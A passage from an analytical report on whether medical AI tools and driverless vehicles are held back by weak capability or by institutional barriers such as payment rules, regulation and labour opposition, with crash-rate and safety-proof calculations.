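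Sedasys may have been little used partly because it was tested against a lower standard than the one anaesthetists set. The main trial compared it with the sedation that the doctor doing the examination and a nurse usually gave, using older drugs. Sedasys did well in that comparison, but an anaesthetist can sedate patients more deeply and treat frailer people. The machine was approved only for light to moderate sedation, and some doctors preferred their patients to be fully asleep. The anaesthetists' professional society, whose members earn fees for sedating these patients, had also opposed the machine.

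The approval also required someone trained in anaesthesia to be immediately available, which reduced what a clinic could save. The financial case was weaker still because an insurer that paid a separate fee for an anaesthetist did not necessarily pay anything extra for the machine. Sedasys therefore faced a deployment stall in light sedation of healthy patients and a capability stall in deep sedation, and it is impossible to tell from its poor sales which mattered more.

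### IDx-DR, which needed no doctor to read the image

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Google's system screened for in Thailand. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

IDx-DR exceeded the accuracy targets set in advance for its main trial, which took place in primary care clinics, the kind of clinic that would use it. The researchers judged it against specialist graders who worked from more detailed photographs, which is a demanding standard. The software also had permission to work alone, and from 2021 it had a billing code, 92229, which lets a clinic charge insurers for a retinal image that software reads alone.

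Use still stayed low. In the first years after the billing code began, insurers received claims for a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of Americans with diabetes. Claims are an imperfect measure of use, because the code also covers rival products and some health systems don't bill for each test, but neither problem is large enough to hide widespread use.

The economics of a small clinic probably best explain why IDx-DR was little used. Suppose a camera, a software licence and staff time cost $12,000 a year, and an insurer pays $40 for each test. The clinic then needs 300 tests a year to cover its costs, and loses $8,000 if it tests only 100 patients. These figures are invented, but any clinic with high fixed costs and few diabetic patients faces the same problem. Patients may also still need to see an eye specialist, since a full examination can find glaucoma and other diseases that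 IDx-DR doesn't look for.

IDx-DR is the clearest deployment stall of the four. It also shows that permission and payment may not be enough to get a system used if a clinic has to buy equipment and add a step to each visit.

### Mammography software that spread without improving accuracy

Older mammogram software had the opposite history. It marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to check but did not rate how suspicious they were. According to Vara, a Berlin company that sells newer breast-screening software, firms such as iCAD and Hologic established these tools from the early 2000s, but the tools marked too many harmless spots.

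Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, began paying extra for the software at about the same time. Within roughly a decade, American clinics were using it on most screening mammograms. Large studies of ordinary practice later found that radiologists were no more accurate with it than without it.

The rarity of breast cancer helps explain how this could happen. Suppose five women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software marks four of the five cancers but also marks the images of 400 healthy women. Only four of the 404 marked images show a cancer. A radiologist who dismisses every mark will be right 99% of the time, and may come to ignore the marks even when they are correct.

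The mammography software was nevertheless easy to adopt. It added only a few seconds to the radiologist's work, because the radiologist was already looking at the image, and it brought in a fee. IDx-DR had better evidence but required a new camera and a new routine. Anyone who judged the two systems by how much they were used would have concluded that the mammography software was more capable.

### What Medicare pays for in 2026

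According to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, Medicare ordinarily pays a hospital a single amount for a patient's stay, based on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is. Buying diagnostic software does not increase that payment, so the hospital has to recover the cost in some other way, for example by shortening stays or saving staff time.

Medicare makes an exception for some new technologies. In August 2026 it approved an add-on payment for Aidoc software that looks for urgent problems on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that hospitals could claim the payment for three years from 1 October 2026. The software's use is assistive, since it moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue.

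Mondaq (2026) gives the formula for the payment. A hospital receives the smaller of two amounts:

- 65% of the cost of the technology
- 65% of the amount by which the cost of the whole case exceeds Medicare's standard payment

For example, suppose the software costs $1,000 for a patient whose treatment costs $20,500, and the standard payment is $20,000. The first amount is $650 and the second is $325, so the hospital receives an extra $325. If the treatment had cost less than $20,000, the hospital would have received nothing extra. The extra payment therefore reduces the cost of trying the software but never covers all of it.

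The approval is weak evidence that Aidoc's software improves care. Applicants have normally had to show that a technology is new, expensive and a substantial improvement on existing treatment. But products in certain FDA programmes could use an alternative route that accepted their FDA status in place of proof of newness and improvement, as HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains. Of the 19 technologies newly approved for 2027, 16 came through that route, according to Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS And LTCH Final Rule* (2026). Aidoc's software had an FDA designation that qualified it for the route. Medicare is closing the route to applications for 2028 onwards, so later approvals should be better evidence that a product helps patients.

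The payment has a start date and an end date, so researchers can use it to test whether price limits use. If hospitals adopt the software after October 2026 and drop it when the money stops, the payment was probably what kept it in use. If they keep it, they presumably think it is worth the full price, unless Medicare has changed its ordinary rates by then. Researchers could also compare hospitals with many Medicare patients to those with few. Comparing patients within one hospital would be less informative, since a hospital that installs the software may run it on everybody's scans.

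### A billing code for work that no doctor does

Another proposal would make it easier to charge for autonomous software. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American clinics and hospitals use to bill insurers, and an insurer cannot recognise a service that has no code. In 2026 the AMA proposed a framework for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses". According to National Law Review, hospitals could use the framework to bill for software that interprets scans, laboratory results or heart recordings without a doctor's analysis.

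The AMA sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous kinds. Augmentative software, the middle kind, produces a new clinical measurement, such as an estimate of blood flow through a coronary artery. The AMA's example of autonomous software is retinal imaging billed under the code that IDx-DR uses.

A code doesn't give a product permission to operate. The software may still need FDA clearance, and a state such as Illinois may still require a person to review its conclusions. The framework also doesn't specify who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong.

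New services often start with temporary codes, which let the AMA collect data on use and results. These codes lapse unless the evidence becomes strong enough for permanent ones, so a hospital takes a risk if it builds its billing system around a temporary code.

Nursing organisations oppose the plan because hospitals could charge separately for an algorithm but not for a nurse. Nurses account for about 30% of hospital labour spending, but hospitals include their work in the price of the room. One analysis found that a large academic hospital could bill for 158,475 items, none of them an inpatient nursing charge. Rebecca Love, founder of the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, warns that money will go to whatever appears on the bill. The history of mammography software partly supports her concern, because payment helped spread a product that did not make diagnoses more accurate.

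For research, the main benefit of new codes would be a better count of how often hospitals use autonomous software, which insurance claims can't show if the software has no code of its own. With separate codes, researchers could see where autonomous use was growing and compare states with different laws. They would still need to follow the patients to find out whether the diagnoses were right.

### Medicare's proposed category for medical software

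Medicare has been working on a broader change for hospital outpatients. In July 2025 it asked the public how it should pay for medical software. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Takes the Next Step on Paying for Medical Software* (2026) recounts that Medicare's method for setting doctors' fees was built around staff, supplies and equipment, and that algorithms fit none of these well. A year after the request, Medicare proposed a temporary category called "Software as a Medical Service".

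The proposal would place such software in Medicare's payment groups for new technology. It would also give the software its own status label, O1, so that Medicare could pay for it separately and track the claims, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. MedDeviceGuide reports that the proposal put 36 billing codes in the category and moved 21 of them from ordinary payment groups to the new-technology ones. It also warns that codes in the category aren't guaranteed separate payment, because some would keep their existing terms.

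Medicare issued its final outpatient rule for 2027 on 4 November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January, according to National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026). Vektor Medical (2026) announced that Medicare will pay separately for at least one software product, its own vMap, which Medicare placed in a new-technology payment group. vMap uses an ordinary heart recording to find where an abnormal rhythm starts, before a doctor treats that spot. Until now, the hospital's payment for the treatment could include the software, so using vMap might bring the hospital no extra money. The announcement suggests that Medicare is moving in the direction it proposed, but one product's payment doesn't show that Medicare adopted the whole category.

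vMap offers a fairly clean test of whether payment was the obstacle. The software is already on the market, and doctors have used it in more than 5,000 procedures. If use rises sharply early in 2027, money is the likely reason. The test will become less clean with time, because a randomised trial of the software has finished enrolling patients and its results could change doctors' minds. A permanent billing code should also take effect in January 2028.

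Comparing programs across the whole category that gain separate payment with similar programs that don't would be more informative than studying one product. Researchers should measure accuracy as well as use, because Medicare may choose to pay for the better programs.

### Vara's permission to clear mammograms without a radiologist

Payment matters less if a radiologist has to read every image anyway. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, although about 97% are normal. In 2026 Vara announced a European certificate for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. MedTech Dive calls this the first such authorisation in Europe. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening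 AI triage*.

The certificate goes further than the one Vara received in October 2025, which allowed its software to act as an independent second reader, and further than the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a radiologist looked at every image. The possible saving in readings is much larger. For 1,000 women, two readers make 2,000 readings. If the software cleared 600 of the mammograms and one radiologist read each of the rest, only 400 readings would remain, a fall of 80%. But no radiologist would have the chance to notice a cancer in the 600 cleared mammograms.

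Vara says the algorithms' performance had little to do with the long wait for such a product. It blames the European Union's AI Act, which requires continuing human oversight of high-risk AI, and changes in a model's performance when it is used with new equipment, different ways of working or a different age group. The AI Act is an institutional barrier, but the second problem is at least partly one of capability, because a system that becomes unreliable when a clinic changes its scanner can't yet do the whole task. Vara's account therefore supports the institutional view less than its opening claim suggests. The company also has a commercial reason to play down doubts about the algorithm.

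Its answer to both problems is a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks equipment changes, the number of cancers found and the share of women called back for more tests. If these measures move outside set limits at a site, ATMON returns that site to full reading by radiologists. ATMON may be slow to detect some errors, because a cancer that the software wrongly clears can remain hidden until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening.

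The certificate permits autonomous use but doesn't require any screening programme to adopt it. Vara itself expects no immediate change, and some national guidelines don't yet allow autonomous reading. If one country changes its guidelines and a similar neighbour doesn't, comparing the two would help show how much the guidelines were limiting the software's use. Records of how often ATMON returns a site to its radiologists would be better evidence of capability than the number of sites that sign up.

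Germany would be a particularly useful place to look. Vara says its software already serves more than 60% of the country's organised breast screening programme, at over 250,000 screenings a month. Unlike the clinics that had to buy a camera for IDx-DR, these sites already have the equipment and know the software. If German guidelines came to allow autonomous reading and the sites still left it switched off, the reason would more likely be doubts about missed cancers or legal responsibility than the cost of installation.

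## Driverless vehicles: what happened when rules were lifted, withheld or imposed

Most of the medical cases are hard to interpret because payment, staffing and clinic routines also played a part. Some driving cases are clearer, because in 2025 and 2026 American governments lifted one rule, declined to relax several others and imposed a new one, while a handful of companies ran much the same vehicles throughout. These decisions created natural experiments that allow before-and-after comparisons. Interpreting those comparisons first requires knowing how well the vehicles drive.

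### Waymo's size and its crash record

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to CBS News. Aguilar Prieto (2026) counted 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, while Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), or nearly 4 million more miles each week.

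Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now applies the same method on its website to all 271.3 million miles.

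The human baseline starts with police crash reports and estimates of total miles driven in the counties Waymo serves. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They also assume that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are when compared with a single company's fleet.

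| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for little of this difference. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

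The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has separately compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas human drivers seldom report them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint and depends on subjective judgements, but Waymo had no part in making them.

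The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes and the different years account for some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the crowded districts where its cars drive. Even against the lower baseline, IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on these streets, but how much less depends heavily on the baseline.

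Other factors may exaggerate the advantage. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. The average includes older cars too, but this is a smaller concern, because a study cited by Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models.

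The crash record has larger gaps. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and too few miles overall to compare deaths. None of the cities in its data has much snow. David Harkey, the institute's president, therefore said only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other developers publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

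### A rule lifted: warning triangles for trucks

Aurora and Waymo asked FMCSA, the trucking regulator, in 2023 to let flashing lights on the cab replace warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 Aurora received a temporary waiver and dropped the suit. It applied for a five-year exemption in April 2026 and received it on 7 October, about three years after the original request.

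The exemption covers any company with Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and accepts its conditions. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists these conditions. The lights must be visible from the front and rear and come on within five minutes of a stop, half the time a human driver has to set out triangles. If a crash happens while the lights are required, the company must report it within five days. Companies must also file a report on their operations every year.

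Between the refusal and the exemption, Aurora gathered experience with the lights under its waivers and added safeguards, and FMCSA cited both. But the agency also seems to have shifted the burden of proof. In 2024 it lacked the information to tell whether lights were as safe as triangles, and that counted against the applicants. When truckers objected in 2026 that the lights might fail or the truck might end up on its side, FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over and that it had no data showing the lights would fail more often, as Land Line reports. This time the lack of data helped the applicants. A new administration had taken office by then, and the agency defended its waiver partly as a way to promote innovation.

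Paccar's request that Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat was a separate obstacle. Aurora had begun runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025, with either nobody aboard or a person in the back seat, and it announced the change on 16 May. No agency had ordered the change, so lifting the triangle rule could not have reversed it. Land Line reported that by October Aurora had extended its routes to Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix. Because this growth came after the change, it is poor evidence of how far the company could operate without people.

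The first runs also took place while the triangle rule was in force and Aurora had no waiver. The rule evidently didn't stop a company from trying a few trucks on one road, where it might be able to send somebody to a stopped truck in time. Doing that for thousands of trucks across several states would be very expensive, so the rule was mainly a barrier to growth.

The published counts of Aurora's fleet measure different things:

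- 109 trucks is the driverless fleet that Aurora reported when it applied in April 2026, six months before the exemption.
- More than 20 is the number it had built by late October but not yet added to the fleet.
- 200 is the number it expected to have in operation at the end of 2026.
- 500 is the number that one haulier, Charger Logistics, has agreed to own and operate, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028.
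- 30,000 is what Aurora expects to have on the road by 2030.

Only the first two describe trucks that existed. "Driverless" is also ambiguous here. In October, Aurora's chief executive spoke of "nobody behind the wheel", which would also be true of a truck with an observer in the back.

The fleet had therefore passed 100 under the temporary waiver, and most of the growth to 200, if it happened, came before or within weeks of the exemption. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the company expected to build 20 trucks a week from early December, or about 1,000 a year. At that rate it would add as many trucks in five weeks as it had planned to add between April and the end of the year. But a company can't set up a production line in two months, so Aurora must have started preparing before FMCSA decided. A simple comparison of the fleet before and after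 October would miss that earlier preparation. Meeting the 2030 forecast would take faster production as well as permission, because going from 200 trucks to 30,000 in four years means adding about 7,450 a year, more than seven times the planned rate.

The triangle rule is still the clearest deployment stall in driving. The effect of the exemption should become clearer in 2027. If production rises as planned and the trucks run with no one on board, the rule was an important constraint. If the trucks still carry observers, there was another obstacle besides the rule. A court could also overturn the exemption. A van driver who works near Aurora's routes has challenged the earlier waivers, although in October a federal appeals court refused to suspend them while it considers the case.

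Another federal exemption had a faster effect. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, soon after regulators approved commercial use of its purpose-built robotaxi, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*. Zoox had the vehicles ready but needed permission to sell rides, so the delay in charging was institutional.

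### A rule withheld: New York, Massachusetts and Washington

New York law requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless taxis in the state outside New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had argued that job losses upstate would spread to the city, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newsmax. In the city, Waymo had a permit at the time to test up to eight cars with a person behind the wheel, but couldn't charge for rides.

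By June, Waymo was running in ten other American cities. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, concludes that Waymo is absent from New York for political rather than technical reasons, and blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions.

Massachusetts similarly held back. Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in the spring after pressure from groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers in the state, according to a *Boston Globe* account cited in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that drivers at an October hearing in the city spoke about their livelihoods and about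 robotaxis that had blocked ambulances elsewhere. The city's disability coordinator supported the cars because some human drivers discriminate against disabled passengers, the same report says. In November, a group led by a former state transportation secretary urged Massachusetts to set up its oversight system before the cars arrive, according to *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026).

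Popa's conclusion is right about the immediate cause. No driverless car can provide a driver's hand on the wheel, and no failed test led the governors to withdraw their proposals. But this doesn't show that the cars could do the job in these places. Buffalo and Boston get a lot of snow, and Waymo's safety record includes almost no driving in it. The company says it has been testing in some of the snowiest American cities, but tests with a person at the wheel are weaker evidence than a record of carrying passengers without one. In February Waymo had not yet applied to test driverless cars in Massachusetts, although the state's transportation department called this the first step, according to CBS News' *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars*. Both states therefore have a deployment stall in ordinary weather, and could still turn out to have a capability stall in winter.

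Washington, D.C., is a cleaner case because snow matters less there and some opponents said openly that safety was not their main concern. Waymo had tested in the city for two years with people at the wheel, covering more than 300,000 miles by July 2026. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a D.C. Council bill that would have let robotaxis operate by 2028, with a limit of 800 across all companies. The bill's sponsor added a right for ride-hailing drivers to unionise, but the bill failed in committee in November on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece that favours the cars, quotes a member who voted against it as saying that he supported bringing autonomous vehicles to the city but worried about existing jobs.

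Protecting drivers' incomes may be a good reason to keep robotaxis out, since drivers would bear most of the loss. A regulator worried about crashes should relent as crashes become rarer, but better technology can't reassure a union worried about jobs, because cars that work are a greater threat to those jobs. The two concerns are hard to separate in practice, because unions also cite safety failures, and each new failure strengthens their case.

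In July 2026, Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* claimed that bills to legalise driverless cars had failed that year in every state where legislators introduced them, including Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon, Maryland and Virginia. This is the union's own count. If it is roughly right, opposition of this kind is common, and the states that already allow the cars may be a poor guide to how quickly the rest will allow them.

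### A rule imposed: California's freeway order

With the freeway order, by contrast, a state took away permission that Waymo had been using. Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and added Miami in May 2026. In April and May, its cars failed several times to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. A couple on one of these rides told CBS News that their car sped up through a construction zone with the police in the distance.

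Waymo stopped freeway rides in May in all four areas that had them, and in June it recalled its cars to correct the software. CBS News reports that the recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the number as 3,800. The cars returned to freeways in July, and Waymo began using Austin's freeways in September.

Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press (2026) gives these dates and reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) linked the construction incident to similar ones on 18 May. The DMV issued its order on 11 November and announced it six days later. The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on California freeways, according to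 *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test there with a specialist behind the wheel.

Most of the evidence here points to a capability stall, even though a ban looks like a deployment stall. Waymo had known about the problem for at least five months, written a fix and trusted it enough to put passengers back on freeways, but its cars then failed again in the same kind of place. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply.

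Waymo probably left those freeways partly because it feared that Arizona or Texas would impose its own ban, or that a jury would punish it for a crash that followed a public warning. But the company kept running on surface streets everywhere, including in California, so it wasn't retreating from legal risk in general. It gave up the one kind of road where its cars had repeatedly failed. This comparison doesn't fully separate technical failure from legal risk, because crashes at freeway speed are also likely to do more harm and cost more in court.

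Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and Waymo's cars might even do so less often per mile. The published crash comparisons can't settle this, because they leave out freeways and count only crashes, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone incidents on Route 101. But human mistakes are mostly independent of one another, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same software. If that software misreads a barrier, it can send one car after another through, as it did with three cars in this case.

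If the company returns to freeways in other states well before California lets it back, that will suggest the remaining delay in California is institutional. If it stays off freeways everywhere until it has a new fix, that will further strengthen the capability explanation.

In November 2026, the same company's cars were in a capability stall on freeways and a deployment stall in Washington. Better software might reopen the freeways to them, but it would not have changed the D.C. Council's vote. A single percentage for "regulation" in driving, such as an average of the two cases, would therefore be wrong about both.

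### Permission that Waymo has barely used

In 2026, California expanded Waymo's permissions much more than it restricted them. A robotaxi company in the state needs approval from the DMV to operate its vehicles and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The DMV approved a large new area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026. The commission suspended the request at one point but approved it in August, about nine months after the DMV's decision.

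The approval covers 18 counties, from Sonoma and Sacramento in the north to San Diego on the Mexican border, and more than triples the service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo immediately said it would expand gradually. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times named San Diego, Torrance, Manhattan Beach and El Segundo as new places with service. Other places may have gained service too, but these four make up a very small part of the 18 counties. Waymo was still checking its technology in Sacramento when it received the permit.

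The long wait for the CPUC's permit seems to have delayed San Diego by weeks at most, and the other counties hardly at all. Waymo had planned to open in San Diego in mid-2026, but it didn't say until July that it would soon test there without a safety driver, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The permit arrived the following month. A company that expects a slow regulator might schedule its preparations to match, so the regulator could still be responsible for part of the delay. But that can't explain why Waymo still didn't serve most of the area after the approval.

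One likely reason is a shortage of cars. If Waymo spread its existing cars evenly over three times the area, each square mile would have a third as many, and the nearest free car would be about 1.7 times as far away on average (the square root of three). Passengers would wait longer, and the cars would drive more empty miles to reach them. To keep waiting times the same, the company would need roughly three times the cars, plus places to charge and clean them. It would also have to make sure the cars can handle each new area.

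The number of rides fits this explanation only loosely. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June and reported over half a million in November, while its stated aim was a million. Both figures are rounded, so ridership could have grown substantially between them, but the California approval had evidently not caused a jump. Low use in the newly approved counties is a deployment stall only to the extent that it results from a lack of cars and depots. Where Waymo is still checking whether its cars can cope, as in Sacramento, nobody can yet say whether the stall is one of capability or deployment.

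### The car, the remote helper and the cost of a ride

The Chinese car maker Zeekr builds Waymo's new vehicle, the Ojai, which is larger and cheaper to produce than the Jaguars Waymo has converted until now. The saving is spread over many trips. If the June recall covered the whole fleet, Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 18 a day for each car. At that rate, a car that lasted five years would make about 33,000 trips. If it cost $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the purchase price would come to around $3 a trip, and halving it would save $1.50. This suggests that a cheaper car would help Waymo's profits more than it would change the price of a ride.

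The cost also depends on how often the cars need human help. A Waymo car that meets something confusing can ask a remote worker for information about the scene. Waymo says that its cars are autonomous by industry standards and that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice. Its crash record includes any benefit from this help, so it is a fair measure of the service but may overstate how safely the software could drive alone.

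The best measure of that dependence would be how many minutes of help a car needs per hour. If it needs two, one person could in theory look after 30 cars, and wages would add little to the cost of each ride. If it needs 20, one person could look after only three. Companies would need more staff than this division implies, because calls for help come in bunches. A power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city might confuse hundreds of cars at once, and Waymo's cars shut down during one in San Francisco. The federal crash database doesn't help, because it puts remote driving and remote advice in the same category, as Teoh and colleagues complain. Until companies publish these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the human driver's work is now done remotely.

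In September 2026 Minneapolis was considering an ordinance that would require every robotaxi to carry a safety monitor paid at least the minimum wage, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). If monitors earned $16 an hour and a car made 18 trips in a 16-hour day, their wages would add about $14 to each trip, several times the assumed cost of the car per trip. Robotaxis would remain legal but lose most of their price advantage over taxis with drivers. If Waymo then stayed away, the low use would be a deployment stall caused by the cost the rule imposed.

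## Proving safety and assigning liability

A driverless car may be safe enough before anyone can show that it is. A regulator who keeps it off the road for lack of evidence causes a deployment stall if the car is safe enough, but is responding correctly to a capability stall if it isn't. The two situations look the same at the time, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to let many of the cars drive.

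### How many miles without a death would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars at the time.

Their simplest test assumes that the cars cover the whole distance without a failure, such as a death. Suppose that human drivers have R failures per mile. If the cars were only as good as human drivers, their chance of driving n miles without a failure would be (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is tiny. To claim with confidence C that the cars' failure rate is below R, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

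e^(−Rn) ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R

With 95% confidence, cars no better than human drivers would pass the test by luck at most one time in 20.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.0000000109. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by R shows that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 would take only six weeks. A regulator who wants the proof before allowing 10,000 cars may therefore never get it.

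Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Waymo was driving nearly 4 million miles a week in mid-2026, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

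The safety engineer Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers these calculations still valid and notes that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years earlier. Fleets have since grown, however, and Waymo has now driven about as far as the simplest test requires, though it did most of that driving after it had permission to carry passengers.

### What Waymo's miles show about deaths

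In August 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over that distance. With no deaths, Waymo could claim a lower death rate than human drivers with about 91% confidence (1 − e^(−2.4)). With no deaths over the 271.3 million miles it had driven by the end of June, the confidence would be just under 95%.

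But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three such crashes and says that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them:

- One person died in San Francisco in a collision between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo. The website Humanoid Liability dates this crash to January 2025.
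- A motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo later that year, landed in the road and died.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

Only the first two fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash came later, in a city the figure doesn't cover. The count could also rise, because *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026), a report from November, describes a person with life-threatening injuries.

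When there are two deaths, the confidence is one minus the chance that cars no better than human drivers would have had two or fewer:

C = 1 − e^(−Rn) × (1 + Rn + (Rn)²/2)

The table shows how much the answer depends on which deaths count and on the human rate.

| Miles driven | Human deaths per 100 million miles | Confidence if no deaths count | Confidence if two deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
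| 220 million | 1.09 | 91% | 43% |
| 271.3 million | 1.09 | 95% | 57% |
| 271.3 million | 0.55 (half the national rate) | 77% | 19% |

The low figures don't mean the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the national rate, but so few deaths can't rule out luck. With two deaths, the cars would need about 578 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the national rate.

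Leaving out crashes that somebody else caused seems fair, but only if the human rate leaves them out too. The human rate of 1.09 includes people whose deaths were not the fault of the driver they collided with, so the 91% is too favorable to Waymo. Counting every Waymo crash would be unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death only once, however many vehicles were involved.

RAND's rate of 1.09 is also disputed. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The site's figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. Adjusting the rate by that ratio would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

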